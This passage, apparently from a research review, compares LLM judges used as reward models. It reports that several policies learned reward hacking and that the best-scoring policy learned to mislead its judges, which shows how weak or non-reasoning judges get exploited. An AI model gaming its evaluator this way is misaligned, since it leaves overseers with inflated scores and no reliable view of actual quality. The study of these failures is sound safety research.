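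Rewarding critique quality brought the judge's critiques closer to human ones. With the reward, 17.1% of the larger judge's correct verdicts came with a critique whose main argument largely disagreed with the human one, down from 25.8% without it. Policies trained with the EnGRICH judge also outperformed those trained with the verdict-only judge, scoring 87.1% versus 83.7% on an instruction-following test and 21.4% versus 19.2% on Arena-Hard's creative writing. Policies trained with Wang and colleagues' method did no better than the verdict-only ones on either test (83.6% and 18.9%).

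### Human reasons as a standard

All these comparisons with people assume that the human reasons are good and that they explain the human choice, but neither is certain. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the choice-blindness experiment with the kind of task that produces preference data. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the page where they gave their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 switches.

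One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Some people's reasons still described the answer they had originally chosen, so not every explanation was invented. The page showed only one answer, which made a switch harder to notice. HelpSteer3's annotators commented on both answers, so they were less likely to confuse the two, but they too may have chosen first and found reasons afterward.

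Like people, judges can accept a false claim about which answer they preferred. Wu told 15 language models, without any pressure, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. But when DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only a verdict, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. It seems to have relied on its written reasons to identify which answer it had chosen.

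Human preferences can be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often form a preference only when asked for one. In data on harmful content, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The jam study suggests that having to give reasons can also change a preference. If this happens to annotators, their reasons and verdicts would agree, and a judge could match both while repeating the same error.

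We also don't know how high a good judge should score. Two careful experts may give different reasons for the same choice, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. Without knowing how well one expert's list matches another's, we can't tell whether 0.4 is poor or close to human performance. Even in the advertisement example, the human list is open to dispute, because three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters with hashtags included and none does without them.

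Another of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how the method can overlook a good reason. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Both answers discuss Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. GPT-5 wrote that the first answer should have considered Douglas Hurd, another minister and the more obvious match for the surname. One annotator had also remarked that the man's real first name was Douglas, but the step that produced the human list discarded this as extraneous. GPT-5 matched all three reasons on the list but got no credit for mentioning Douglas Hurd. Training a judge on such lists would not reward it for making this point.

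*R-Align* (2026) uses a less rigid comparison. A language model identifies the decisive factors in a human expert's explanation and checks whether the judge's explanation captures them. A judge can then pass without repeating every minor point, but it still fails if it gives a better reason in place of the expert's.

Critiques can also be tested by whether they help improve an answer. Li and colleagues gave critiques to two other language models, which used them to revise answers to mathematics, coding and chat prompts. Answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with critiques from the other judges tested. A critique that identifies a real error can do well on this test even if no annotator noticed the error.

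None of these measures shows that the reasons produced the verdict. A judge could recognize the better answer from its style and then list the faults an expert would probably mention. Wang and colleagues' prompt asks the judge to predict which answer human experts will favor, which encourages it to predict their reasons too. The higher accuracy on JudgeBench suggests that training on reasons changes more than the judge's wording, but the training could have made the judge better at recognizing errors without making its verdict depend on the faults it lists. A swap test could help show whether it does, but none of the three training studies included one.

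## Training models on the scores of explaining and non-explaining judges

A policy learns from a reward model's scores, so the most direct test of explaining is to train some policies on judges that explain and others on judges that don't. The policies trained with human reasons don't provide this comparison, because all of their judges wrote critiques. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge.

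The reference judge reasoned at length and scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models then trained on up to 165,000 examples to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 − d²/81, where d is the distance from the reference score, so an error of 3 points gave a reward of 0.89 and an error of 9 gave 0.

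The researchers used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. Each answer's reward was the mean of the judgment distribution. The reference judge then graded the resulting policies on 1,000 new prompts.

### Similar agreement, very different policies

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 fixed examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

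α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same answer, and D_e is the average squared difference if the scores were paired at random. If D_o is 1.2 and D_e is 12, alpha is 0.90. The table gives alpha times 100.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, as graded by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
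| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Highly rated |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Highly rated |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Nearly every policy ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. The reference judge's ratings rose at first and then collapsed for policies trained with non-reasoning judges, but kept rising for those trained with the 4B and 8B judges that reasoned at length. A judge's agreement did not predict which pattern its policy would follow. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still led to reward hacking, while three judges that each had agreement of about 86 produced policies that ranked very differently.

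A fixed test set can hide such a difference because it contains few of the answers a policy will find during training. Suppose a judge gives a 9 instead of a 2 to a kind of answer that makes up one in 1,000 test examples. This adds 0.049 to D_o, so if D_e is 12, the judge's agreement falls by only 0.4 on the table's scale. But a policy that finds this kind of answer can produce it every time.

### How much reasoning, and whose

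Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning by training 8B judges on reasoning that the reference judge had written at low, medium and high effort. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Going from 43 to 200 tokens raised agreement by 6.1 points, and going from 200 to 982 raised it by another 3.3. Longer reasoning also led to policies that the reference judge rated more highly. The low-effort judge was at a slight disadvantage because it had about 125,000 training examples, while the other two had about 165,000.

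Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing the reference judge's reasoning, also led to reward hacking, much as the non-reasoning judges did. The original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge with no further training, produced little improvement.

Rubrics written by the reference judge raised the agreement of an untrained 14B non-reasoning judge from 41.7 to 60.9. Even with the rubrics, policies trained with the fine-tuned version of that judge still ended in reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed reward hacking, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

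Reasoning also helped in a smaller test of pairwise judges, whose verdicts matched the reference judge's 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without it. Training a model with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, because the pairwise judge had to compare every answer with all the others sampled for the same prompt.

### When the standard is itself a model

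When Liu and colleagues inspected the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to mislead the judges.

This changes what the high ratings mean. The amount by which a training judge overrates an answer has two parts:

training score − true quality = (training score − reference score) + (reference score − true quality).

The experiment measures only the gap between the training judge's score and the reference judge's score. For example, a policy's answers might deserve a 2 but get a 9 from the training judge. If the reference judge gives them a 2, the measured gap is 7. If it gives them an 8.5, the measured gap is only 0.5, even though the answers are no better. A low rating from the reference judge is therefore more informative than a high one in this experiment.

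There may be another reason imitating the reference judge's reasoning mattered so much. A small judge that learns to reason like a larger one may acquire its weaknesses as well as its skill. A policy that learns to exploit the small judge would then tend to exploit the larger one too. The experiment can't separate the effects of shared skill from those of shared weaknesses, because the reference judge is its only measure of quality.

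A second model judge, GPT-4.1, did not expose the problem. It scored a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B at 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The Arena-Hard gains from rewarding human-like reasons also depend on a model's verdicts, so the same caution applies to them.

One alternative is to check the results with a panel of models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy written criteria for medical and scientific answers, and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the panel. At each checkpoint, they measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b,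 it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, agreed with the panel. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Yet judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model even to the policy trained with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, so the rubric's criteria were partly at fault.

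Judges on a panel can also share weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. Three judges from different model families then assessed the answers, and the panel accepted an answer only if all three did. It accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before the training and 65% after.

### A study in which judges without reasoning won

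Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite in creative writing. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It gave its verdicts without reasoning and matched the votes 79% of the time. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before answering while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge.

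The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The policies trained by non-reasoning judges led by an average of 126 points at their peaks, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. They then lost 60 points by the end of training, while the policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130. Accuracy predicted policy quality poorly even within a single judge's training. A reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version that had reached 82.3%.

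In both studies, the best judges worked like the reference judge. Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that reasoned, and the judges that imitated its reasoning did best, while Raychev and colleagues got the best results from judges that didn't reason, using a reference judge that didn't either. The studies also conflict less than they appear to, because the reasoning judges in the creative-writing study learned by reinforcement alone, and judges trained that way failed in both studies. The non-reasoning judges in the creative-writing study learned by imitation, so that study compares two training methods as well as two kinds of output.

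It is also unclear whether the policies trained without reasoning wrote better stories. A different Qwen3 model preferred their stories in about half of the comparisons (42 of 80). In one setting, 94% of their stories at peak rating began with the same line.

The effect of size was more consistent. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula in which a policy's Elo rating rises by a fixed amount each time the number of parameters doubles.

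| | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without reasoning | +176 | +136 |
| Judges with reasoning | +119 | +116 |

Larger judges remained useful even when they were bigger than the policy. But the formula's six coefficients were fitted to only 16 training runs, and the gain from a single step up in judge size could differ greatly from the average. With a 4B policy and judges that didn't reason, going from a 4B to an 8B judge added only 46 points, while going from 8B to 14B added 117. With reasoning, the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one.

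### Judge capability and the pace of reward hacking

Answers to math problems can be checked without relying on a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on math with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Reward hacking began sooner when they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning protects a judge during training, although they made both changes together, so the effect may not come from reasoning alone.

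The protection can weaken during training. The normal judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as training went on. The judge's parameters never changed, so the policy's answers must have caused this. A judge that checks carefully on a benchmark may therefore check less carefully when a policy is trained on its scores.

Having an opponent write the critique worked better. When Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to argue against its own solutions and showed the judge those arguments, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and did not then decline. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%. The improvement resembles the result of the human experiments, in which people judged their confidence more accurately after giving reasons against their own answer.

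Weakening a judge also widens the gap between its ability and the policy's, so either the judge's weakness or the gap could determine how quickly reward hacking develops. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing two small policies with judges of different sizes, in 12 combinations, on school mathematics. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. The table shows five judges of the 0.5B policy. AUC is the probability that a judge, before training, scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Onset is the point at which the judge accepts half the share of wrong answers it would originally have rejected.

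| Judge | AUC | Steps to onset | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 45 → 99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 25 | 27 → 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 44 | 28 → 76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26 | 27 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 192 | 16 → 47 |

Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, but it reached onset after about 26 steps instead of 90. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the gap between judge and policy determined the timing. A second planned comparison was also evidence against the gap explanation, but Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

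When explaining makes a judge more accurate, it doesn't always make the judge harder to exploit, although these results suggest that it should. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), judges compared mathematical answers with a reference answer. Fine-tuning a small judge that wrote out its reasoning raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% in cases that a rule-based check had missed. But a policy trained with the fine-tuned judge learned to exploit it, and its best average on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original judge. Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained a policy on a judge that gave direct verdicts. The judges also differed in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

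### Checking an answer and solving the problem first

Differences in the kind of reasoning may explain some of these conflicts. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted 72% of the policy's answers before training and 94% afterward, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low by design because the policy had to answer without reasoning.

The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when told to write down its own answer before making any comparison. It could see the policy's answer in both cases.

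A simple bound shows what went wrong with recomputing. If a judge solves a problem independently and accepts only matching answers, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance then can't exceed its own error rate:

P(accept | wrong answer) ≤ 1 − P(judge solves the problem).

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. The actual figure was 71.9%, so its recomputation can't have been independent of the answer it was checking. A judge that starts its critique from the policy's answer can repeat the same faulty steps and approve them.

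When Zhou rewarded the policy only for matching a solution that the judge had produced without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented false rewards, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. In a test on programming tasks, a system wrote 16 programs per problem and kept one the judge favored. The judge accepted a larger share of these chosen programs than actually worked. With an 8B judge, committing to a solution first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. With a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. A judge of stories or advice has no single answer to commit to. Zhou suggests it could commit to a rubric instead, but has not tested this.
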